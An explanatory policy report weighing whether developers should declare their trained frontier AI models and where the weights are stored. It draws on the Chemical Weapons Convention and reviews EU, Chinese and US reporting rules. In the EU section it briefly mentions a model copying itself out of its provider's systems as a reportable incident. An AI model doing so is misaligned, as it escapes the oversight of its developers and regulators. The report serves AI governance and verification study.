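# Declaring Trained Frontier AI Models and Where Their Weights Are Stored

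## Trained models, their weights and the chemical weapons precedent

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. When a company finishes training one, it has a set of files that it can use to serve customers, keep for its own staff, shelve, publish or forget about. Should a developer have to tell a national regulator or an international body which frontier models it has already trained, and where those files are stored? The duty would cover models that already exist, including those the public has never seen.

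The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, offers an arms control precedent. Besides banning chemical weapons, it required each state that joined to declare the agents it held, their tonnage, the coordinates of the bunkers where they were stored, and the plants that had made the weapons since just after the Second World War. How well that duty would carry over to AI depends on how far a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, resemble a bunker full of nerve agent.

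### What a trained model consists of

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published more about it than most developers publish about their models. It was close to the frontier when it was released, though it is far behind now. The model is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on 405 billion adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are close to random and the network produces gibberish.

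In each training step, the network receives a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program measures how wrong the predictions were, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes before moving on to the next batch. Meta trained the model this way on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and then put it through shorter rounds of further training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant.

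Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For Llama that gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the figure Meta reports. Laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before a run begins. Someone who has only the finished file can count the weights but can't calculate the training compute, because the number of tokens comes from the developer's own records.

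The weights matter more to a declaration than anything else in this process because anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data, the 16,000 chips or the developer's permission. At two bytes per number, the Llama file is about 0.8 terabytes, and Meta also made a lower-precision version that runs on a single server.

A copy is any stored instance of the weights, and a model usually has many. During a run, the training program saves snapshots, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. After the run, there is a final version, along with backups, lower-precision versions, and one instance in the memory of each group of chips that serves users. These serving instances are created and deleted as demand changes. Meta also let anyone download Llama's weights, which makes it an open-weight model, and after that neither Meta nor anyone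 else could have listed all the copies.

Developers can also derive new models from Llama. Within weeks of the release, Nous Research, a small American lab, had trained the 405B model further and published the result as Hermes 3. Nvidia later cut the 405B model down to 253 billion weights, trained it further and released it under a new name. Meta's licence lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs, which transfers some of its ability to a network that shares none of the original weights. A hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does, can identify an exact copy of Llama but not any of these derivatives.

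### What states had to declare, and how inspectors checked it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). *Article III* of the Convention requires each state to submit declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. The state must first declare whether it owns or possesses chemical weapons, or whether there are any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If so, it must specify their precise location and total quantity, and provide a detailed inventory and a general plan for destroying them.

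The wording on jurisdiction or control covers weapons that belong to somebody else. A state must report another state's weapons on its soil and arrange with the owner for the full details to be declared. If it can't get them, it must explain why. A government would be in roughly this position if a data center on its territory held a foreign developer's weights.

The details are in the Verification Annex, a technical appendix that is much longer than the treaty proper. Under Part IV(A) of the annex, the OPCW receives three kinds of information about a stockpile:

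- the total quantity of each chemical;
- the name and geographical coordinates of each store, with a site diagram that shows the boundary and the position of every bunker or storage area;
- an inventory for each store, broken down by form of storage (shells, bombs, bulk containers), with the type, the size or calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical in each.

Many of the other rules are meant to prevent vague or understated declarations. A state must identify each agent by its standard chemical name, structural formula and registry number, not just a national code name. It must also list empty munitions, with the chemical they were meant to hold, and declare a mixture under its most toxic component. Binary weapons, which keep two components apart until use, count as the finished agent, in the quantity that a reaction with perfect yield would produce, so a state can't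 understate its arsenal by declaring only the ingredients.

By the time it submits the declaration, the state must freeze its stockpile by securing its stores and moving no weapons out of them except for destruction. It may continue routine maintenance, but it may not replace the agent or the munition bodies. Because of this freeze, an inspector who arrives some weeks after the declaration should find the same shells in the same bunkers, and any difference is suspicious.

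Inspectors come promptly after the declaration. They check the identity and quantity of the chemicals and the types and number of munitions, and can choose to count the whole store, particular buildings, or every item of a particular type. As they count, they attach seals that would show if anyone had removed stocks, and they may tag individual items for later sampling. Inspections and monitoring by on-site instruments then continue until the store is empty. OPCW staff choose which store to visit so that the timing is unpredictable, and give 48 hours' notice.

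*Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), an overview for a seminar in Beijing, described three benefits of accurate declarations. They allow less intrusive inspections, because inspectors ask for more access when they find a mismatch on paper. They make cheating easier to spot, since every state reports its imports and exports of certain chemicals country by country and the OPCW can follow up ambiguities. And a state with a clean record can point to it when a rival accuses it, which may spare it a challenge inspection. Tanzman and Kellman also warned that if many states file late or inaccurately, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise". They presented these as hypothetical examples, three years into the treaty's life and before undeclared stocks came to light in Albania, Libya and Syria. Their overview is therefore better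 read as an account of how the system is meant to work than as proof that it does.

### Past production, transfers and old weapons

The CWC also covers past activity, mostly back to 1 January 1946. The drafters chose that date based on how much information states were likely to have, and they worried less about older plants because of the kinds of weapon those plants had made.

The backward-looking duty is widest for production plants. A state must declare any chemical weapons production facility it has had at any time since 1946, even one that the government tore down in 1960. Part V of the annex, the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, sets out what the declaration must contain. For each plant, the state gives the owners and operators since 1946, the location down to the building number, the dates of construction and major modification, what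 the plant made, when and in what tonnage, and its annual capacity. It reports when production last took place, whether the plant still stands, and if not, when and how it was destroyed. States must also declare laboratories and test sites that existed primarily to develop chemical weapons, giving their location and the general scope of their work. States have declared 97 production facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that uses the figure as a precedent.

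A state must declare the chemical weapons it has transferred or received since 1946 only if the amount exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. It names the supplier, the recipient, the dates and, as precisely as it can, where the items are now. Transfers of production equipment must be declared whatever the amount. If records of either kind of transfer from 1946 to 1970 are incomplete, the state provides what it still has and explains the gap. The drafters assumed that records from 1970 onwards existed.

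The treaty also covers private industry. It sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds the agents themselves and a few close precursors, which have hardly any lawful use. Schedules 2 and 3 hold chemicals with civilian markets, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks as well as mustard gas, and phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Parts VII and VIII of the annex, in the consolidated text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, require a state to declare within 30 days every plant site that has made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons at any time since 1946. The declaration gives the address, the owner, the quantities and dates, and where the chemical was sent, if known. Because the weapons purpose triggers this duty, no minimum quantity applies, whereas a plant making a Schedule 3 chemical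 for ordinary commerce has nothing to declare until it passes 30 tonnes a year.

The declaration requirements are looser for old and abandoned weapons. Part IV(B) of the annex, *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, covers munitions from before 1925, munitions from 1925 to 1946 that have decayed past use, and weapons that one state left on another's territory. For these, a state mostly has to provide whatever relevant information is available, including location, type, quantity and condition "to the extent possible". If it finds more later, it must report them within 180 days.

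Under Article III(2), a state may choose not to declare chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1 January 1977 and that remain buried, or weapons dumped at sea before 1 January 1985. The exemption was meant to spare states the danger and expense of recovering weapons that posed little risk where they lay. The strictest declaration system in arms control therefore has a deliberate gap, though the drafters set the dates early enough that no state could dump a stockpile at sea just before the treaty and leave it undeclared.

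A register of AI models would need its own starting date and its own rule for poor records. Frontier models have existed for only a few years, which makes the job easier than it was for chemical weapons. But old weights remain usable for longer. A shell from 1930 has usually corroded, while weights that a company retired three years ago work as well as they did when released, if the disk is still readable.

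### Matching the treaty's items to AI

Several proposals for governing AI have borrowed from the CWC, though usually with computing hardware in mind. The draft AI treaty that cites the 97 production facilities does so to support declaring clusters of AI chips. It also notes that the older agreements had a useful side effect, since once states have declared their facilities, certain activities become illegal anywhere else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models a regime for computing power on the OPCW's declarations, routine visits and challenge inspections, with reporting built into the chips, usage logs from cloud providers and audits of large data centers. It holds that the OPCW's system makes covert programs difficult to sustain. That is fair, but three states kept stocks off their declarations, which suggests that covert programs are still possible.

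The table extends the comparison to the models themselves. Some of the pairs are close and others are a stretch.

| What the CWC covers | Nearest AI counterpart | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical agent, by name and tonnes | Weights, by model name and hash | Good for identity; tonnes have no real equivalent |
| Munition or bulk container | A copy in a given form: checkpoint, backup, serving instance | Fair, but serving instances come and go with demand |
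| Store, with coordinates and site diagram | Data center or other storage site | Good for large sites; a copy also fits on a portable drive |
| Production plant since 1946 | Training cluster | Fair; the same cluster trains many models and serves users |
| Transfer above one tonne a year | Sharing, licensing or publishing weights | Weak; the sender keeps its own copy, and one file is the whole model |
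| Laboratory or test site for weapons development | Research group and its smaller experimental runs | Loose; most such work never leads to a frontier model |
| Old or buried weapons | Retired models on backup media | Weak; weights do not decay |
| Seals and tags on the stock | Hashes and access logs | Partial; a seal shows removal, and copying removes nothing |

Existing proposals concentrate on the production row. An inspector can infer a good deal about what a declared nerve-agent plant made, because it had one main job and a known annual capacity. A training cluster also has a capacity, measured in operations per second. A regulator could in principle divide a year of that capacity by the compute of a typical frontier run to get a ceiling on how many such models the cluster could have produced. But the ceiling would be loose, because much of a cluster's time goes into experiments, failed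 runs and answering users, so capacity alone can't show that a model is missing from a list.

### Weapons for destruction, models in use

The first big difference is that states declared their weapons under the CWC in order to destroy them. A state had to start on its most dangerous weapons within two years of joining and finish within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, with extensions to fifteen years at most. The inventory was therefore the first step towards destruction. The burden shrank as the stock did, and when a store was empty the OPCW confirmed it, removed its instruments and stopped inspecting. The freeze was also bearable because the weapons were due to be destroyed and nobody had a lawful use for them in the meantime.

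Frontier models are lawful products that people use every day. A developer that had to freeze its copies in place couldn't serve customers, repair a failed machine or move to a new data center. A declaration of models would therefore be an ongoing record of a business's operations, with no end date for reporting.

A different part of the CWC does offer a useful precedent. Even Article III covers one lawful item, the tear gas and similar agents that police forces hold for riot control. A state declares each agent's chemical name, formula and registry number and updates the entry within 30 days of a change, but it doesn't have to declare how much it has or where it keeps it.

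The system for civilian chemicals is much larger, and Tanzman and Kellman expected it to make up the bulk of what states would declare. A plant must file an annual report under Schedule 2 if it handles more than a threshold amount in a year, which ranges from one kilogram for the most worrying chemicals to one tonne for the least. The report gives the plant's owner, address, main activities and production capacity, the quantities it made, used, imported and exported, and the purposes. Schedule 3 plants report quantities in broad bands, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. Under these rules, inspectors may visit a site at most twice a year, for up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant.

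This civilian system mostly records activity at known sites and doesn't require a record of where every drum of thiodiglycol is. A proposal that developers declare every copy of every model therefore follows the CWC's rules for weapons, while a proposal for a list of models, owners and main sites is closer to its rules for industry. Both can fairly cite the treaty as a precedent, so the choice between them depends more on whether one thinks an existing frontier model, once outside its developer's control, is as dangerous as a Schedule 1 agent or more like an industrial chemical that a small number of people could misuse.

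The second difference is that model weights are easy to copy. Making a tonne of nerve agent takes a plant, precursors and time, and a second tonne takes nearly as much again. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 16,000 chips, but copying the finished weights takes about eleven minutes over an ordinary ten-gigabit data center link and leaves the original in place.

Counting a stockpile works less well for weights than for shells because weights can be copied. A state that hides one per cent of its shells keeps roughly one per cent of its arsenal, so inspectors who find the rest have achieved nearly all of their aim. But if a developer leaves one copy of a model off its list, whoever holds that copy has the entire model and can make a thousand more the same day. The total quantity, which Part IV(A) requires first, is therefore of little use for regulating weights. The number of places where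 a model is stored matters mainly because more places are harder to guard.

Copying also makes seals less effective. Under the annex, continued inspection of a chemical weapons store is meant to ensure that nobody removes weapons undetected. But a thief can copy a weight file without changing the original, so its hash will still match the declaration at the next inspection. Detecting copying would require monitoring when the weights are read or transmitted, which means monitoring the network and the people with access.

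*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds a similar problem with verifying how models are used. It is difficult to verify anything about all the running instances of a model, since an inspector would first have to know of every instance. The most promising solution in the paper is to hold the weights in a small number of monitored locations, secure enough to withstand insiders, including the developer itself, and it says that investment in this has to start early. This would be a rough equivalent of the CWC's freeze, but the order would be different. Chemical weapons mostly stayed in their bunkers while governments negotiated, so states could start with a declaration and secure the stores at the same time. Weights would have to be confined before they were declared, because a list of storage sites can only cover the copies that the developer knows about.

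## What developers must already report in the EU, China and the United States

The closest thing in force today to a declaration of frontier models is a notice that developers must send to the European Commission. The notice is short and mainly covers how much computation was used to train the model and how the developer calculated that amount. China requires a longer filing, but it covers services offered to the public. For a little over a year, a US federal order required large developers to tell the government who owned and possessed their weights, until a new president revoked it.

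### The EU's notice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides, using criteria in an annex, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

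Comparing a model with the most advanced ones takes testing and judgement, so Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its page for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

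The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. A developer may use the rule of thumb that yields Llama's total, or multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Either way, the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement.

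The compute count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes failed experiments and tests. It also excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs. A distilled model can therefore stay well below the threshold even if its parent is above it.

Article 52 requires a model's "provider" to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Companies allocate chips to a large run long before it starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute in advance. A notice can therefore be due before training is finished.

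The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The guidelines specifically name the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider calculated it. The provider submits the notice through a confidential document platform. The notice doesn't have to include a hash of the weights, the number of copies or the name of the data center that stores the weights.

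The Act also requires a provider to keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process and computing resources, and to give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) on request. The provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission regards theft of the weights, or the model copying itself out of the provider's systems, as a serious incident that the provider must report. The voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, goes furthest. It calls for a registry of where weights are stored, but that registry stays inside the company.

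One notice can also cover many sets of weights, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, including later fine-tuning and lower-precision versions. A company therefore doesn't have to file a new notice for every update, and the Commission's files may not match the list of products on sale.

The ambiguity already affects another duty, the public summary of training data that every provider must publish. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, August 2026) found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna, OpenAI might not owe a second summary. Outsiders can't tell whether a required summary is missing or none was required, and a register of models with the same rule would have the same problem.

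The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Above the cutoff, the company must send its own notice. The Commission says few modifications currently reach this level, so most derivatives of a model like Llama are not reported to it.

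### Arguing a model off the list, or putting one on it

When it notifies, a provider may argue under Article 52(2) that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite being over the threshold. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as the number of weights and the training techniques. Safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests don't count as an argument, because they only mitigate the risks of a model that is still classified as a systemic-risk model.

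Filing these arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the model leaves the class from the day the provider is told of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

"High-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models, and the Commission makes that comparison at the time of notification, so the standard rises each year. The developer of a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may reasonably argue in 2027 that it no longer is. This suits a law about risks to the European market, but it works less well for a register of existing weights, because an old model can drop out of the class while its weights remain usable.

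If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody reported, it may designate the model, and the provider may be fined for not reporting it. The provider's duties then apply from the date the model crossed the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if the annex criteria support it. The provider of such a model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

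The Commission can learn of a model through a formal alert from a panel of 60 independent scientists. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has held its first meeting, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. These routes should work tolerably well for a model that millions of people use, but for one on an internal server, only the whistleblower channel seems likely to produce any information.

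Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty began, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or a count of the notices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says only in general terms that the AI Office has received information and held technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025.

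In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not tell reporters which model versions were available in the EU, according to the German trade article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Trade secrets can explain some omissions from a public list, but hardly the omission of the name of a product on sale.

### Models that are old or were never released

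The Commission expects a provider to notify it while training a large model that the provider intends to place on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has an exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exception seems to cover every model still in training, but the Commission expects the notice because the provider intends to market the model.

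If a company trains a model for release, notifies the Commission in week two, and then shelves the model because it fails a safety test, the Commission will already have a notice. If the company built the same model purely for its own research, it would not have to notify the Commission, even though the two model files could be identical.

The Commission also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used internally to handle insurance claims would presumably qualify. One that only helps a laboratory's researchers design the next model probably would not, though a lawyer could argue that the next model is the service. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the law should be interpreted.

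The EU rules cover a developer anywhere in the world if it puts its model on the EU market. A developer in California or Hangzhou that keeps its model off that market isn't covered, even if it stores the weights in a European data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies by territory.

Article 111(3) gives providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, when the rules began, until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but left this deadline unchanged, according to the amended text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Llama 3.1 405B is in this group, as are the most capable models of 2023 and 2024, so the EU will learn about them last.

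The extra time depends on when the model was released, not when it was trained. If a company had finished a model by 2 August 2025 and planned to release it later, the Commission expected a notice within two weeks of that date. This is the only time EU law has included something like a declaration of models already trained but not released, and it covered only those that companies planned to release.

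The Commission also doesn't require a provider to retrain an old model, or to retrieve information about its training data where that would be a disproportionate burden, but the provider must disclose and justify any missing information. The chemical weapons treaty treats incomplete transfer records from before 1970 in much the same way. Article 111(3) has no rule for a model that its provider withdraws before August 2027, so a company could plausibly argue that it has no obligations for such a model.

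### The Commission's first formal requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

A law firm's account on Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, on safety and security, covered how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent evaluators assess the models, and how providers monitor the models once they are on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks with the AI Office. It sought those summaries and an explanation of how the companies comply with copyright law.

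Accounts differ on who received what. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an October news report, says the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, so it links that number to the other subject. Cornelißen, relying on Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to firms outside the informal talks, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. According to an article on Mondaq, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models were among the recipients. The disagreement remains unresolved because the Commission has withheld the names.

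None of these accounts mentions a request for a list of trained models or of the places where their weights are stored, though the Commission may have the power to make one. Article 91 lets it demand any additional information it needs to check that providers meet their duties, which include securing the model and its physical infrastructure. It would be odd if the Commission could assess that security but not ask where the weights are stored. A provider who answers incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly risks the same fines. Providers therefore have something close to a duty to give correct and complete answers, but only to questions the Commission asks.

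### China's filings

China's rules focus on automated services that can shape what people read and say. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs two procedures to identify these services, and people often confuse them.

China's older requirement is algorithm filing, under the 2022 *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation* from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which the CAC interprets broadly. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to show the public. The CAC has thirty working days to check the filing and issue a number, which the provider displays on its site or app. The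 provider must report changes within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of ending the service.

Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended this filing to services that generate text, images, voices and video, and to companies that supply the technology for other providers' services. The CAC publishes batches of these filings, listing the company, the name of the algorithm, the product and its main purpose.

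The newer procedure covers generative AI. Article 17 of the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment in addition to the algorithm filing. In practice, the CAC has turned this requirement into a separate filing that a company completes before it opens a model to the public. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the file and may test the model before the national office decides.

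The file is mostly about content. It includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules that human labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. A 2024 technical document set minimum sizes for some of these, such as 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. The application also covers the sources of the training data and the computing resources behind the model, so the CAC learns more about how a filed model was made than the European Commission does from a notice. A regulator could pass or fail a model on this file without holding its weights, and neither the 2022 Provisions nor the Interim Measures require a company to submit the weights or report where it stores them.

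Companies that build an app on an already filed model, usually by calling it through an API, register the app with the provincial office, which is a lighter step than filing. Registration links the app to the filed model and its developer, and the EU has no public equivalent.

The CAC publishes the names and number of filed generative AI services. It had filed 302 by the end of 2024, with 105 apps registered at provincial level, and by the end of March 2025 the figures were 346 and 159. According to official figures, more than 700 services had been filed by the end of 2025. These totals don't show how many frontier models exist, because the filing system has no compute threshold and counts a bank's customer-service model the same as a leading laboratory's flagship.

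Recent changes have not altered this structure. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. In November 2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI services replaced the 2024 technical document. An amended Cybersecurity Law with a general provision on AI risk monitoring took effect in January 2026. All three deal with how companies run and supervise their services, and none creates an inventory of weights.

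The main gap is in Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which exempts companies and research bodies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can train a frontier model, use it internally or sell access only abroad, and file nothing under these rules. The filing duty applies to the service, regardless of the model's age. A company that opens a 2022 model to the public now must file, and one that retires a model can submit a cancellation form and keep the weights on its servers.

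### The American order that covered possession of weights

Of the three, the United States came closest to requiring developers to declare their trained models and where the weights are stored. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government require information from industry. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Department was to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to national security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons.

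The companies had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. The first was any current or planned training, and the measures that protected it from sophisticated attackers. The second was "the ownership and possession of the model weights" of any dual-use foundation model, and the physical and digital security around them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

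The order covered both ownership and possession of the weights. A laboratory may own a model whose weights sit on a cloud company's servers, or license it to a partner that keeps its own copy, and a complete answer would have named all of these parties. The duty applied to the weights of "any" such model, with no condition that the developer had released it or planned to. On a natural reading, this includes a finished model that a company had kept to itself, as long as the company was still developing such models.

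Until the Commerce Department set a permanent definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold was ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B fell below it. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power. Developers had to report who possessed the weights, but the order did not expressly require them to report where the weights were stored or how many copies existed.

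In January 2024 the Biden administration announced that it was using these powers to compel reports from developers. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation requiring regular reports. Each quarter, an American company would have had to notify the bureau if it was carrying out, or planned to carry out within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it had acquired or planned a large computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent questions on the order's three subjects, and could have added others bearing on safety or national security. The company would have had thirty days to answer. Once it had reported, it would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

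The bureau expected no more than about 15 companies to have to report, which suggests the paperwork might have been small. But the proposal covered only companies with a recent or planned training run or computing cluster. A company that had bought or inherited a finished model, and was training nothing large, would not have had to report. The proposal would therefore have tracked active laboratories well but been less useful for counting existing models.

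President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized the rule. The government has never published what the companies reported about who held their weights, so the episode shows that a government can ask developers for this information, but it reveals very little about how well they answered.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

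California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Models deployed before 2026 and left unchanged need no report.

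Unlike the EU's notice, California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries could reveal that a powerful unreleased model exists, depending on what the company assesses and how much detail it gives, but the law doesn't require a list of models that officials could check them against. Developers must also report a theft of weights if it leads to death or injury.

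New York and Illinois have followed California with frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses much of California's framework, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. It also requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identifying the company, its owners and a contact. A binding filing with a named authority is the right kind of document for declaring models, but this one registers companies, so state officials may not know which models a developer has on its servers.

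In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), which relies on the sponsors' summary, the bill would cover developers based on how much they spend on AI research and set tiers of duties by developer size. The duties include model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The summary includes no register of models or weights, though an auditor with enough access might incidentally find an undeclared model.

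The bill had not passed by 1 December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so California's quarterly summaries might survive. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. This last requirement could lead to disclosure of some models used only internally, since a laboratory would use those for such work. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats control.

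The table sets the regimes side by side. "Existing" means trained before the duty took effect.

| Regime and status | Existing models | Unreleased models | Holder of the weights | Location of the weights | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Yes, if on the EU market; those released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Only if meant for the market, or used internally to serve others | Provider only | Not in the notice; the Commission could perhaps request it | No |
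| China's filing and registration, in force | Yes, if a public service uses them | No | Service provider, and the filed model behind an app | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Yes, above the threshold, for companies still developing such models | Yes | Yes, both owner and possessor | No, only the location of large clusters | No |
| Proposed Commerce rule of 2024, never final | Only if the company had a recent or planned large run or cluster | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, through follow-up questions | Not a listed subject | No |
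| California SB 53, in force | Partly; a report is due only for new or substantially modified models | Partly, through summaries of internal risk assessments | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer and its owners, without a list of models | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in December 2026 | Not clear from the sponsors' summary | Possibly, under Trahan's reworked text | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

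## The case for declaring every existing model and every copy

None of these laws makes a developer list every frontier model it has trained and every place where it keeps the weights. Two detailed studies of how states could check each other's AI work don't go that far either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) works through three examples: locating AI chips, checking that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and checking that a test result belongs to the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals with rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

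Neither study proposes a declaration of existing weights modelled on the CWC. The case for one has to draw on arguments made for related purposes, mostly about chips, future training runs or emergency shutdowns. Not all of these arguments support every part of a full duty, which would cover every finished frontier model, released or not, and require declaring a hash of its weights, the holder of each copy and the address of each storage site.

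### A starting point for later limits

Suppose several states agree to cap the compute of any new training run from 1 January. A year later, inspectors find a model that performs far better than the cap should allow. The company says it finished the model in December, before the cap applied. To disprove this, the inspectors would need evidence of when the model was trained.

Verifiers could look for unaccounted chip time. Scher and Thiergart want data centers to keep a registry of what their chips do, so that a verifier can confirm that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. But the registry would begin when the agreement does, so it can't settle what happened the previous December. The company could also say that it had found a more efficient way to train. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects training to keep getting more efficient under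 a compute cap, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

If each developer files the hash of every frontier model it holds on the first day, it can't later pass off a secretly trained model as an old one. Any strong model that turns up later must either be on the list or match a training run recorded since. The hash also stops developers from padding the list with models they haven't trained yet to cover future cheating, because nobody can later train a useful model to match a hash filed in advance. Further training changes the hash, so developers would also have to report new versions of listed models.

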